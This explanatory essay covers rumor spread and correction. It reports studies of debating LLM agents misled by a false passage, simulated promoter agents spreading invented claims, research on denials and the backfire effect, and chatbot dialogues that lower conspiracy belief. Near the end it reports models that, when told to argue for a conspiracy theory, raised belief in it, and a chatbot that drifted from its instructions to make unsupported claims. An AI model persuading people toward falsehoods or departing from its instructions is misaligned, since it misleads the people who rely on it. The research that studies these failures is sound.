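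Researchers gave three agents questions about common sense, trivia or morality, and let some of the agents read a passage supporting a wrong answer. A single agent's accuracy fell by 12 to 43 percentage points after it read a false passage relevant to the question. Irrelevant passages usually did little harm. The passage's style, whether rumor, hoax or plain statement, made little difference.

The three agents then debated for up to five turns. A debate can look robust because the uninformed agents, which had not read the false passage, outnumber the misinformed one. To separate the effect of this majority from the effect of discussion, the team compared each debate with a majority vote among three copies of the same model that read the same passages but never communicated.

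| Agents that read the false passage | Debate compared with a vote without discussion |
|---|---|
| None | About the same accuracy |
| One of three | Never significantly better, and 7 to 12 points worse on moral questions when agents voted after debating |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better when agents voted after debating, though Llama 3.3 often gained nothing |

When only one agent is misinformed, the others can outvote it, but in a debate it may persuade them. When most agents are misinformed, a vote tends to make their error the group's answer. A debate can help then, because some agents doubt the false passage even after reading it. But when all three agents had read it, the debate still scored 16 to 45 points lower than a single agent that had read nothing.

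The misinformed agent disagreed with the others more often, so they had more opportunities to switch to its answer, but it was not unusually persuasive. They adopted its answer more often when it spoke last (24% to 62% of disagreements) than when it spoke first (at most 17%).

A one-sentence warning that the extra information might be unreliable raised the agents' accuracy by up to 18 points when they voted, and did no significant harm when the passage was true. Adding an agent to list unsupported claims never raised accuracy, perhaps because it responded only after the others had given their solutions. The debates used the passages that had proved most misleading. Unlike Caplow's soldiers, the agents could not check anything themselves.

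Agents with a memory and access to the web have more ways to keep a rumor going. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a network in which some agents had instructions to promote one of 540 invented claims. The other agents judged the claim themselves, remembered their conclusions and published a supporting article if they accepted the claim. Any agent could find those articles in later searches.

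In the worst case, 96% of the ordinary agents accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell after the promoters stopped, because their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Interventions cut acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%. Refutations of the specific claim and corrections by the platform worked better than general precautions. These rates depend on the promoters, and the simulated web started with only background pages on each topic, so the rates are weak evidence of how often agents spread rumors in ordinary use. The persistence of the claims is more informative, since any system that stores its own conclusions could have the same problem.

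### Adding up true reports

A rumor can also start from reports that are all true. Suppose one post says that an ambulance stood outside a school at noon, and another says that the school canceled its afternoon concert. A reader may conclude that a pupil was badly hurt, although neither post says so. The ambulance may have come for a teacher who fainted, and the school may have canceled the concert because the pianist was ill.

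Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*, tested 14 models on 1,090 rumors from six events on Twitter. The models often accepted claims that no single post established, and a majority vote among several agents did not remove the error. The researchers designed the feeds to mislead, so the models' acceptance rates do not describe what happens when a chatbot summarizes ordinary posts. Still, the result means that anyone checking a summary has to check the connections between its sentences as well as each sentence.

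### Why agreement among models is weak evidence

Voting may fail because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but there was no way to tell from the vote which model to trust.

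*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that the errors rise and fall together exactly. It gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of similar size, and each pair has correlation r, then averaging their forecasts is worth as much as averaging this many independent ones:

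effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For three models with a correlation of 0.77, this gives 3 / 2.54, or about 1.2. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would give about 2.1. Adding more models hardly helps, because at a correlation of 0.77 even a thousand would give only 1.3.

More accurate models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they were more accurate. Models from different developers can also miss the same questions. In a small test with 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found six that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got wrong.

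None of these tests concerned rumors. With a new rumor, the models may also have retrieved the same page, in which case their agreement is little better as evidence than five news reports copied from one post. This overlap is harder to see in a network of agents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Social Networks of LLM Agents* that each agent takes in only part of what it receives, so you can't tell a real consensus from herding by mapping who talks to whom.

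### Keeping a record of sources

A record of where each text came from would reveal some of this overlap. Liu suggests linking every text to its source, every rewrite to the material behind it, and every edit to the claims it changed. If ten websites published the third summary about Pellbrook Dairy, a search tool with these records could trace all ten to one union official and count them as one source. It could also retrieve the original sentence, which included the word "may" and said the claim was unconfirmed.

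The record should probably be separate from the prose, since attributions in the text are among the first things lost in a rewrite. It would also need to cover inferences. Hu and colleagues recommend that systems note unresolved connections when they pass a report on, so that later agents don't mistake repeated agreement for independent evidence. In the school example, the system would note that no report links the ambulance to the concert.

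Such a record would let a model or a reader find the one person worth asking about the rumor, though it would not establish whether the union official was right. It would work only if every system in the chain preserved it, and someone who wants a rumor to spread has good reason to remove it.

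## Which denials reduce belief in a rumor?

If a record of sources traces the rumor about Pellbrook Dairy's Anstow plant to the union official, and the official was wrong, the company will want to deny that the plant is closing. Denials lower belief in rumors on average, but some belief usually remains, and much of the reduction can fade within weeks. Researchers have compared denials that differ in their source, the reasons they give and their format. They have also largely overturned the warning, which shaped professional advice for years, that denying a rumor tends to make people believe it more.

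### Honesty counts for more than rank

Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000), in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, examined two qualities of the person issuing a denial, honesty and what they called appropriateness, a combination of knowledge and status. A denial lowered belief and anxiety more when people saw the source as honest. Appropriateness made no overall difference to either, although the denial lowered belief most when people thought the source had both qualities. A plant manager's rank may therefore make a denial more effective if people think the manager is honest, but it does little to make up for it if they don't. President Roosevelt had more knowledge and status than anyone else who could deny the rumors about Pearl Harbor, but many of the students who knew of his speech still believed the rumors.

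*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages* (Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues, 2005) reports three laboratory simulations with a rumor about an e-mail virus. The simulations provided some evidence that denials with strong arguments and a reassuring tone reduced both belief and anxiety. The denial's wording and its source's credibility made a noticeable difference among participants who felt that the topic affected them.

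That last result is a little surprising. The researchers worked from a theory called the elaboration likelihood model, which says that people weigh arguments carefully when a subject affects them and otherwise rely on shortcuts, such as whether the speaker is an expert. *Countering Anti-Vaccination Rumors on Twitter* (Kim, 2019) describes a 1981 experiment in which strong arguments had more effect on people with something at stake, and an expert source had more effect on everyone else. By that logic, the source of a denial should matter least to the people the rumor threatens. The virus simulations suggest the opposite. Perhaps participants who didn't care about the virus had little belief or worry for a denial to reduce.

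Kim also ran an experiment in which 400 people read a rumor against vaccination and then a rebuttal from either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or an ordinary Twitter user. The rebuttal's arguments were either strong or weak. The CDC's rebuttal lowered anxiety more. How much people's belief in the rumor changed depended on their existing views of mandatory vaccination. Strong arguments from the CDC made people more willing to vaccinate a child than weak ones did, but weak arguments worked better when they came from the ordinary user. Kim suggests that people respond best when the quality of the argument matches what they expect from the source, but one experiment is not enough reason to recommend weak arguments.

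Belief and anxiety can evidently change independently, and people may not act in line with either. *Rumors during organizational change* (Bordia and DiFonzo, 2013) points out that people often act on rumors they don't believe, as a precaution. A Pellbrook worker may accept the company's denial and still apply for another job.

DiFonzo told Jeremy Caplan of Time magazine, in *How to Combat Gossip*, that in his experiments with Bordia, "no comment" left people more uncertain and made them suspect a cover-up. The exception is a company that never comments on rumors of a certain kind and says so in advance, because listeners then can't infer anything from its silence about a particular rumor.

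### Death panels

The most thorough experiments on denying a real political rumor concern the health care reform that President Obama signed in March 2010. The plan had included payments to doctors for counseling patients about end-of-life care. In the summer of 2009, opponents said the plan would force elderly people to discuss euthanasia with officials, and Sarah Palin, the former governor of Alaska, wrote that "death panels" would decide who deserved treatment. Within a week, 86% of Americans had heard her claim. Despite many public denials, about a third still believed it in July 2010.

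In *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, Berinsky (2015) tested several ways of correcting the rumor about death panels. In May 2010, he randomly divided a national online sample of about 1,700 adults into five groups. A control group read nothing. The second group read a news story that quoted opponents of the reform warning of death panels. The third read the same story followed by a description of the law's real provisions, with supporting quotes from the American Medical Association and AARP, an organization for older Americans. The last two groups read all of that plus a denial, from the Republican senator John Isakson in one group and the Democratic representative Earl Blumenauer in the other.

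Everyone then said whether the reform required elderly patients to meet government officials to discuss options "including euthanasia". The table shows how many rejected the rumor. Attentive readers are those who passed two checks that they were following the survey's instructions. About 700 of them answered again a week later.

| Story | Everyone | Attentive readers | Attentive readers a week later |
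|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 57% | 57% |
| Rumor only | 45% | 46% | 43% |
| Rumor and nonpartisan correction | 57% | 60% | 51% |
| The same, plus the Republican | 58% | 69% | 58% |
| The same, plus the Democrat | 54% | 60% | 53% |

In the full sample, every correction raised rejection of the rumor by 9 to 13 percentage points over the rumor alone, and none of these differences is likely to be due to chance. The corrections mostly worked on people who would otherwise have been unsure. Of those who read the rumor, 19% or 20% accepted it whether or not they also read a correction. A denial may therefore persuade undecided people more than convinced believers.

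Berinsky concluded that the best debunker is someone who speaks against his own political interest. This makes sense because a Republican gains nothing by defending a Democratic president's law, and listeners from both parties can see that. DiFonzo had given similar advice during the 2008 campaign, when he said that a leading conservative should deny the rumor that Obama was a Muslim. Berinsky's experiment supports his conclusion only modestly. Among attentive readers, the Republican correction beat the Democratic one by nine points, a difference that chance would produce about 15% of the time if the two worked equally well. In the full sample the lead was four points. The Republican correction did do better among attentive supporters of both parties, however. One politician had called the rumor nuts and the other had called it a blatant lie, but people in a later survey by Berinsky found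 the two quotes equally strong.

Within a week, rejection of the rumor fell by 7 to 10 points in the groups that had read a correction, mainly because people went back to being unsure, but hardly changed in the other groups. Rejection was still 15 points higher among people who had read the Republican version than among those who had read only the rumor, but the differences among the five groups were no longer statistically significant overall.

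Correcting the rumor also did little to raise support for the law. Among attentive readers, 42% supported it after reading only the rumor, 48% after the Republican correction and 37% after the Democratic one. In *Brief 31*, a summary for the research network EGAP, Cooperman treats that last figure as a backfire. The five-point drop could easily be due to chance, and it concerns opinion of the law, not belief in the rumor. Cooperman also states that nonpartisan corrections "do not work", which is hard to reconcile with the 12-point gain in the full sample.

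### Does a denial help the rumor by repeating it?

Berinsky's other experiment tested the common worry that a denial might strengthen a rumor by repeating it, through the illusory truth effect. In October 2010, he gave 1,000 people one of three stories: the rumor alone, a correction that described the law without mentioning the rumor, or both together. Both corrections used the Republican senator. There was no group without a story.

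| Story | Rejected the rumor, everyone | Rejected at first, people who answered twice | Rejected a month later, same people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumor only | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| Correction only | 54% | 55% | 53% |
| Rumor and correction | 60% | 63% | 55% |

The correction that repeated the rumor initially did six points better than the one that avoided it. That gap is small enough to be chance, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if repeating a rumor made a correction less effective. A month later, the two corrections did about equally well.

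Berinsky then tested the effect of having people revisit the rumor. Some of those who had read it answered questions about who had said particular quotes, including one that warned of a government plan to "pull the plug on Grandma". Others answered only a question about a politician's former office. Among people who had read the rumor without a correction, the extra questions lowered rejection from 54% to 42%. Among those who had also read the correction, rejection fell only from 62% to 58%.

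The 12-point drop falls just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.06), and the 4-point drop could easily be noise (p = 0.72). Berinsky still concludes that merely repeating a rumor increases its power. His data support that claim somewhat for a rumor that nobody corrects, but very little for one that comes with a good correction.

### Why "that is false" is not enough

People can accept a correction and still reason as though they had never read it, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The standard experiment, which Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, uses a story about a warehouse fire. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were true* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes how the experiment worked.

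Students read a series of messages about the investigation of a fire that might have started with a short circuit in a closet's wiring. Some then read that flammable materials had been carelessly left in the closet, and later that it had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read the false detail used it more when they explained the fire. The difference was very large, about 1.5 standard deviations.

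Laurent and colleagues repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. The sixth of 15 messages reported cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in the closet, and the thirteenth corrected it. Participants divided ten points among four possible answers to questions such as where the explosions had probably happened, instead of writing their own explanations. As before, those who had read the false detail relied on it more than those who had not. The sample is small, but researchers have found the effect with other stories too.

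One explanation is that the false detail and the correction compete in memory. The question about explosions brings the gas cylinders to mind automatically, and the reader must make an effort to recall that they were never there. Another is that the correction, by saying the closet was empty, removes the cause of the explosions without supplying a new one, so readers fall back on the gas cylinders. Johnson and Seifert, in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, tested a prediction of the second explanation, that a detail should have more influence if it supplies a cause than if the story just mentions it.

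If corrections fail because they leave an event unexplained, they should work better when they supply another explanation. Johnson and Seifert tested this in a 1994 paper, using a story about a fire first blamed on paint and gas in a closet. Readers who were given evidence of arson mentioned the paint and gas less often than readers who learned only that the closet had been empty. A denial that says what really happened, or what people mistook for the rumored event, gives readers another explanation to use.

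Berinsky's corrections described the provisions on end-of-life counseling, so readers could see what the opponents had distorted. His experiments therefore never tested a bare denial such as "that is false", which might have reduced belief less.

### How large is the effect?

Several meta-analyses have combined the results of correction experiments. Most report a correlation, r, which converts to a difference in standard deviations, d, with the formula d = 2r / √(1 − r²) if the groups are equal in size. The table gives the results as d.

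| Meta-analysis | What it measured | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell* | Effect of corrections, all subjects | 0.75 |
| Same | Claims the researchers had made up | 1.09 |
| Same | Claims from the real world | 0.28 |
| Same | Political claims | 0.30 |
| Same | Health claims | 0.56 |
| Chan and Albarracín (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* | Effect of corrections on scientific claims | 0.39 |
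| Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* | Influence left after a correction | 0.10 |

With a difference of 0.39, the average person who had read a correction would believe the claim less strongly than about 65% of people who had not. That is a useful effect for a few sentences of text, but it falls far short of eliminating belief in the claim.

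The gap between invented and real claims is the most important one for rumors. Participants in a warehouse experiment hear the invented claim about gas cylinders once, from a stranger, and have no reason to care about it. A real rumor may have reached them many times through people they trust. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections are less effective when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had heard it repeatedly, and when the correction was delayed. All three conditions are common for a rumor that has spread widely.

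The estimated influence remaining after a correction is much smaller than in the original warehouse study and barely distinguishable from zero (p = .045). The continued influence effect is probably real but modest on average. That average could include some corrections that fail badly and others that work almost completely.

Chan and Albarracín's figure comes from a dispute over their 2023 meta-analysis, which reported that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler and colleagues objected that this result mixed two comparisons, one with belief just before the correction and one with belief before people heard the claim. Suppose people rate their belief in a claim at 2 out of 10 before they hear it, 6 after they hear it, and 4 after a correction. The correction has lowered belief by 2, but belief is still 2 above where it started. Counting the reduction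 as +2 and the remaining increase as −2 gives an average of zero.

A zero on that measure means that the correction undid half of the damage, though many readers would think it did nothing. In their reply, Chan and Albarracín defend the combined measure but agree that corrections have an effect, which they put at 0.39. They also found signs that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections failed, so the true effect may be smaller.

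### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

Researchers worried that denying a rumor could increase belief in it long before anyone tested the idea on politics. The University of Queensland's *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, a project description from 2002–2004, states that a simple denial can often have this effect, but it offers no data.

The worry that denials backfire combines two claims. One is that a denial strengthens a rumor by making it more familiar. The other is that when a denial challenges a belief people care about, they defend it and end up holding it more firmly.

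Much of the concern about familiarity comes from a study of a CDC leaflet that listed "facts" and "myths" about flu vaccination. According to Berinsky, people sorted the statements almost perfectly right after reading it. People tested 30 minutes later made more mistakes, and they more often mistook myths for facts than the reverse. This is a good reason not to rely on a list of myths. But comparing people tested immediately with people tested later can't show that readers ended up worse informed than if they had never seen the leaflet.

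The best-known evidence that a denial can strengthen belief comes from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler's *When Corrections Fail* (2010). They gave people news articles containing misleading political claims, and some of the articles included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not possessed weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had.

Nyhan, Reifler and Ubel (2013) later tested a correction of the death panel rumor. They expected its effect to depend on how warmly people felt toward Palin and how much they knew about politics. Nyhan (2013) reports that the correction lowered belief among people who disliked Palin and among her less knowledgeable supporters, and backfired only among her politically knowledgeable supporters. Berinsky found no such backfire when he corrected the same rumor with a Republican senator's denial, which made both Republicans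 and Democrats more likely to reject the rumor.

A correction can easily appear to backfire in one subgroup by chance. Suppose researchers test corrections in 20 independent subgroups, and the corrections have no effect. Each subgroup has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant rise in belief, so the chance of at least one such rise is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. An apparent backfire is also more surprising than a correction that works, and will probably get more attention.

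Larger studies looked for the backfire effect and didn't find it. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter reported five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. The experiments covered 52 topics, chosen because they were political issues on which people would be expected to resist correction, and none of the corrections backfired.

Nyhan changed his view of the effect's importance, writing in *Why the backfire effect does not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that other researchers and the media had exaggerated how general the early finding was. Corrections usually make people somewhat more accurate, but the gain often fades, or politicians and the media undo it by repeating the false claim. This pattern is much closer to what Berinsky saw over a week and a month.

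A denial can still fail or annoy people, and it may lead a few groups to believe the rumor more. But someone with good evidence against a rumor shouldn't keep quiet for fear of a backfire.

### Should a denial name the rumor?

For people who have already heard a rumor, the evidence no longer supports the old advice never to repeat it. That advice assumed that repetition did more harm than the correction did good. Berinsky's correction worked at least as well when it included the rumor, and readers can hardly reject a claim without knowing what it is. Caplan quotes DiFonzo's example of a company that announces "Our food products are safe" without explaining why, which will leave its customers wondering what has happened.

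A denial may introduce the rumor to people who have never heard it. Laurent and colleagues describe experiments by Connor Desai and Reimers (2019) that used the warehouse story. The control group never read the original claim about paint and gas, but did read a correction saying that a closet "reportedly" containing them had been empty. This group mentioned the paint and gas as often as people who had read the claim. Connor Desai and Reimers thought the correction might have planted the idea. Laurent and colleagues suggest that the correction might instead have fully worked on those who had read the claim, and that both groups were guessing at plausible causes of a fire.

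Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick tested this risk more directly in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020). In three experiments with 1,718 people, participants who read corrections of claims that were new to them held no stronger misconceptions a week later than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections. So the risk of spreading a rumor by correcting it seems small, even among people who haven't heard it before.

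Leaving a rumor alone can still make sense when few people have heard it. In DiFonzo and Bordia's survey of public relations professionals, several said they had ignored rumors that then died out (Holmes, 2002). If only six people in an office have heard that Pellbrook is closing the plant, a denial on the evening news would spread the rumor to thousands more people for almost no benefit. Someone could talk to the six people instead.

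The advice can therefore be narrowed to naming the rumor once, to people who have probably heard it, and saying clearly in the same sentence that it is false. A headline such as "Will there be death panels?", close to the one above Berinsky's rumor story, goes against this advice because it repeats the claim and leaves the answer for those who read on.

### Fact first, myth first or a sandwich?

Communication guides also disagree about whether a denial should start with the fact or the rumor. Some put the fact first so that readers remember it. Others start with the rumor so that readers know what the correction refers to and see the truth last. The "truth sandwich", which the linguist George Lakoff popularized, puts the rumor between two statements of the fact. The examples below are invented.

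| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Fact first | "The machines went for repair. The rumor that the plant is closing is false." |
| Myth first | "A rumor says that the plant is closing. It is false. The machines went for repair." |
| Truth sandwich | "The machines went for repair. The rumor that the plant is closing is false. The machines will be back on March 3." |

Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues compared correction formats in four experiments, published in 2021 as *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*. All the main formats reduced belief, and the differences between them were small and inconsistent. The researchers concluded that giving people the correct information matters far more than the order in which it is presented.

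A truth sandwich does no harm, and it may suit readers who see only the first line. But this order can't make up for a missing reason. Without the repair, the examples above would only state, once or twice, that the plant is not closing.

### Rewriting a denial

Suppose Pellbrook Dairy publishes the statement "Reports that Pellbrook Dairy is closing its Anstow plant are false." This names the rumor and clearly rejects it, but it gives no reason and comes from the party with the most to gain from being believed. It also doesn't explain why trucks took away two bottling machines on Monday, so workers have to come up with their own explanation.

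A better version might read:

> The Anstow plant is staying open. On Monday, people saw trucks remove two bottling machines, and a rumor spread that we were closing. That is false. The machines went out for repair and will be back on March 3. The union official who first raised the alarm has read the repair contract and our order book and now says she was mistaken. We know this has been a worrying week, and the plant manager will answer questions in the canteen at noon today.

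The repair explains what people saw, so they no longer need the closure rumor to make sense of it. The contract and the order book are evidence, and someone outside management has checked them. Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the false claim, so the union official is the most valuable person in the statement, and she has no obvious interest in protecting the company. The last sentence acknowledges the worry and gives people a way to test the answer.

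The company should issue its denial quickly, because more people hear and repeat the rumor each day. The denial also needs to reach many people. Pal, Chua and Goh surveyed 276 people for *Debunking rumors on social media* to find out what would make them share a denial, and one reason was the belief that sharing it helps spread the truth. The company should also repeat the statement a week or two later, when the effect of the first one may have faded.

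None of this would excuse the statement if it were untrue. If Pellbrook closes the plant in the autumn, it will have lost the reputation for honesty that people need to believe its next denial. DiFonzo advises companies to confirm true rumors. If managers have not decided, they can at least limit the uncertainty, for example by promising not to close the plant before June. Holmes reports that DiFonzo and Bordia recommended such limits when a company can't settle the question completely.

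### The evidence for each feature

The last column rates how well the evidence supports the advice, which is different from how much the feature changes belief.

| Feature | Advice | Evidence | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Give specific evidence | Strong arguments helped in Bordia and colleagues' virus simulations; other researchers cite Chan and Albarracín's 2023 meta-analysis for the finding that detailed corrections work better | Fairly strong |
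| Alternative cause | Say what really happened | Readers of the warehouse story relied less on the false cause when they had another; Walter and Murphy found larger effects for corrections that appealed to coherence (r = .55, against .35 overall) | Strong for invented stories, thinner for real rumors |
| Source | Use someone the audience considers honest, ideally with no interest in the denial | Honesty mattered more than rank in Bordia and colleagues' closure study; the Republican debunker did best in Berinsky's first experiment | Moderate for honesty, suggestive for the unlikely partisan |
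| Tone | Reassure people | A reassuring tone helped in the virus simulations | Weak, since it comes from one rumor in a laboratory |
| Order | Use whichever order is clearest | Swire-Thompson and colleagues found little difference between formats | Fairly strong |
| Timing | Reply early and repeat the denial | Walter and Tukachinsky found that delay weakens corrections; Berinsky's gains shrank within a week | Moderate for speed, indirect for repetition |

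## Do corrections from a chatbot change what people believe?

A written denial gives everyone the same argument, but people believe a rumor for different reasons. One worker at Pellbrook Dairy may point to the trucks as evidence that the plant is closing, and another to what the union official said. A chatbot can ask each worker for their reason and respond to it. In experiments, conversations of this kind lowered belief in conspiracy theories, usually by more than a general list of facts did. When researchers told models to argue for a conspiracy theory instead, most of the models raised belief in it by about as much as the corrective conversations had lowered it.

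### Talking people out of a conspiracy theory

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) suspected that earlier corrections had failed because their evidence was too weak or too general. According to the Los Angeles Times (2024), they first asked Americans how strongly they believed 15 common conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US military is hiding evidence of a UFO landing in Roswell, New Mexico. The researchers then invited participants to describe a theory they found compelling and explain why, and 72% did. They randomly assigned 60% of this group to discuss the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, and the rest to have a conversation about something unrelated.

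A model condensed each person's account into one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds of conversation, answering the evidence the person had given. Afterward, the person rated the statement again.

Participants' belief in their conspiracy theory fell by about 20% on average after they talked with the chatbot. A fall of that size would take someone from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale, so many participants probably still thought their theory more likely true than false. Their belief in other conspiracy theories fell too. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and the rest as misleading, so the persuasion did not depend on false claims.

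In 2026, the journal Science published a warning about the paper, Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which explains that the team had applied its screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. That September, the team posted corrected files in its data archive, *Data from* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). The main analyses now cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and belief still falls by about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*) that he and his students had reproduced the results in two independent experiments.

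The team contacted participants in the first of its two studies again after 10 days and after two months, and the effect was still there. Such persistence is unusual; Berinsky's corrections of the death panel rumor, for example, lost much of their effect within a week. *Errata for Conceptual Replication of Four Key Findings about Factual Corrections* withdraws a claim that fact-checks from the 2020 US election still had a detectable effect after more than two weeks, but not the finding of an effect after one week.

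### What makes the conversations work?

A chatbot supplies evidence, but it may also seem neutral, and it gives long, patient replies. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed features like these one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 Americans.

In the first experiment, the researchers told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. Other groups got replies about half as long, or talked to a model instructed to inform rather than persuade. None of these changes substantially weakened the effect. In the second experiment, the researchers replaced the conversation with a single message written for the participant, which also worked.

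The effect shrank substantially only when the researchers told the model to persuade people without using evidence or arguments. In those friendly conversations, the model still said that the theory was false but gave little or no support for the claim.

The experiment can't rule out a smaller role for tone or length. The researchers chose group sizes for an 80% chance of detecting a change that halved the effect, so they could easily have missed a feature responsible for a fifth of it.

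People might also change their minds because they think a machine is impartial. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. Everyone had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, but the researchers told some people they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or about 12%, and the label made no significant difference. Among those told to expect an expert, 45% later described their partner as human and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result.

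The conversations also reduced belief in other claims that experts reject, such as pseudoscientific ones, but by only 5 points. Why these beliefs changed less is unclear. Boissin and colleagues also cite a working paper in which AI-written corrections persuaded people more when the label credited them to a human expert, so whether labels matter is not quite settled.

Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 US presidential election. Conversations that addressed a participant's own claim lowered belief more than a simple statement that the claim was incorrect. Tailoring the arguments to the person's values worked no better than tailoring the information. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to prejudice in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*. The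 Anti-Defamation League supported their study, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had 1,224 participants.

### Experiments that found less

Conway's University of Maryland thesis, *Reducing Conspiratorial Belief in 2020 Election Fraud Using ChatGPT*, found that brief factual rebuttals from ChatGPT rarely changed the minds of people whose belief rested on distrust, strong certainty, moral conviction or party loyalty, even when the rebuttals were personal and civil. This is nearly the opposite of what Hopkins and colleagues found about the same election, where belief fell most among those who had believed most strongly.

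The results may conflict partly because, as Conway reports, ChatGPT drifted from its instructions and made unsupported claims, which would weaken any treatment that depends on evidence. The larger falls among firm believers also call for some caution, because people with the highest ratings have the most room to fall, and extreme ratings tend to move toward the middle on a second measurement. Hopkins and colleagues still have the stronger evidence for an average effect, with nearly two thousand participants and a comparison group, but Conway's result is a reason to doubt that the effect reaches everyone.

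People may also soften their beliefs just by thinking about them. Brewminate describes an experiment in which belief in conspiracy theories fell after people reflected on them, whether or not they also used a chatbot. Reflection can't explain the 2024 results, because the comparison group had also described and defended their theories before chatting about something else. The order of the questions could still matter, so in *Just the Facts* one group rated its belief before giving detailed reasons for it, and the conversation was still effective.

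### Days after a shooting

A model's training data contains decades of rebuttals to conspiracy theories about the Kennedy assassination or the moon landing, but none to a new rumor. On July 13, 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a campaign rally. *Information from social ties predicts conspiracy beliefs* reports a survey from later that week, in which 53% of respondents had heard a rumor that the shooting was staged and 41% had heard that Democratic operatives planned it. Close to a third of those who had heard the second rumor thought it was very or somewhat likely to be true.

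Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran an experiment 3 to 11 days after that shooting with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it. They ran another with 1,042 people 6 to 8 days after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants discussed their theory with a model instructed to reduce their belief, read a list of the known facts, or talked to the model about something else.

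| Comparison | Trump shooting | Kirk assassination |
|---|---|---|
| Debunking conversation against an unrelated one | −7.0 points | −7.5 points |
| Debunking conversation against the list of facts | −5.6 points | −6.5 points |

The figures measure belief in the theory that participants had described in their own words. The list lowered belief by only about a point (the first row minus the second). Both the list and the conversation supplied facts, but only the conversation addressed each participant's own reasons.

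The model argued differently when few facts were available. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, and in conversations about that shooting, the share of the model's sentences that used evidence and logic was 9.7 percentage points lower than in conversations about classic conspiracy theories. The model more often stressed how little was known, asked what evidence would support or challenge the person's suspicion, and recommended reliable sources. More was known about Kirk's killer, and the model argued about that case much as it did about the classic theories.

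Belief fell by about the same amount in both cases, which complicates the finding that facts are what lower it. Pointing out that a suspicion lacks support may itself be a good argument. The model's reply to one participant was, in effect, that incomplete information about an event is different from a deliberate cover-up.

A drop in belief doesn't necessarily make people more accurate, though. In both experiments, the conversation lowered belief in "hidden or undisclosed factors" behind the attack by more than seven points. But days after the Trump shooting, the motive was still unknown, so it was reasonable to agree that there were such factors. The conversation did not raise trust in the official explanation of that shooting, possibly because there wasn't a clear one yet. It did raise trust in the official account of Kirk's death, by about five points compared with an unrelated conversation.

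The debunking conversations had mixed effects on how people reacted to later attacks. Two months after the first Trump shooting, a second gunman hid on Trump's property, and prosecutors later charged him with attempted assassination. People who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that most people would never learn the truth about the new incident. After the Kirk study, the researchers asked about a shooting at a Latter-day Saints church in Michigan. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on suspicions about that attack, but people who had had it scored 3.3 points lower on belief in conspiracy theories in general, a barely statistically significant difference. The Kirk follow-up is the more trustworthy test because the researchers had registered their analysis in advance.

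### Models that argue for the falsehood

If a model persuades people by supplying many relevant facts, it might persuade them equally well with invented ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it between 25 and 75 out of 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory.

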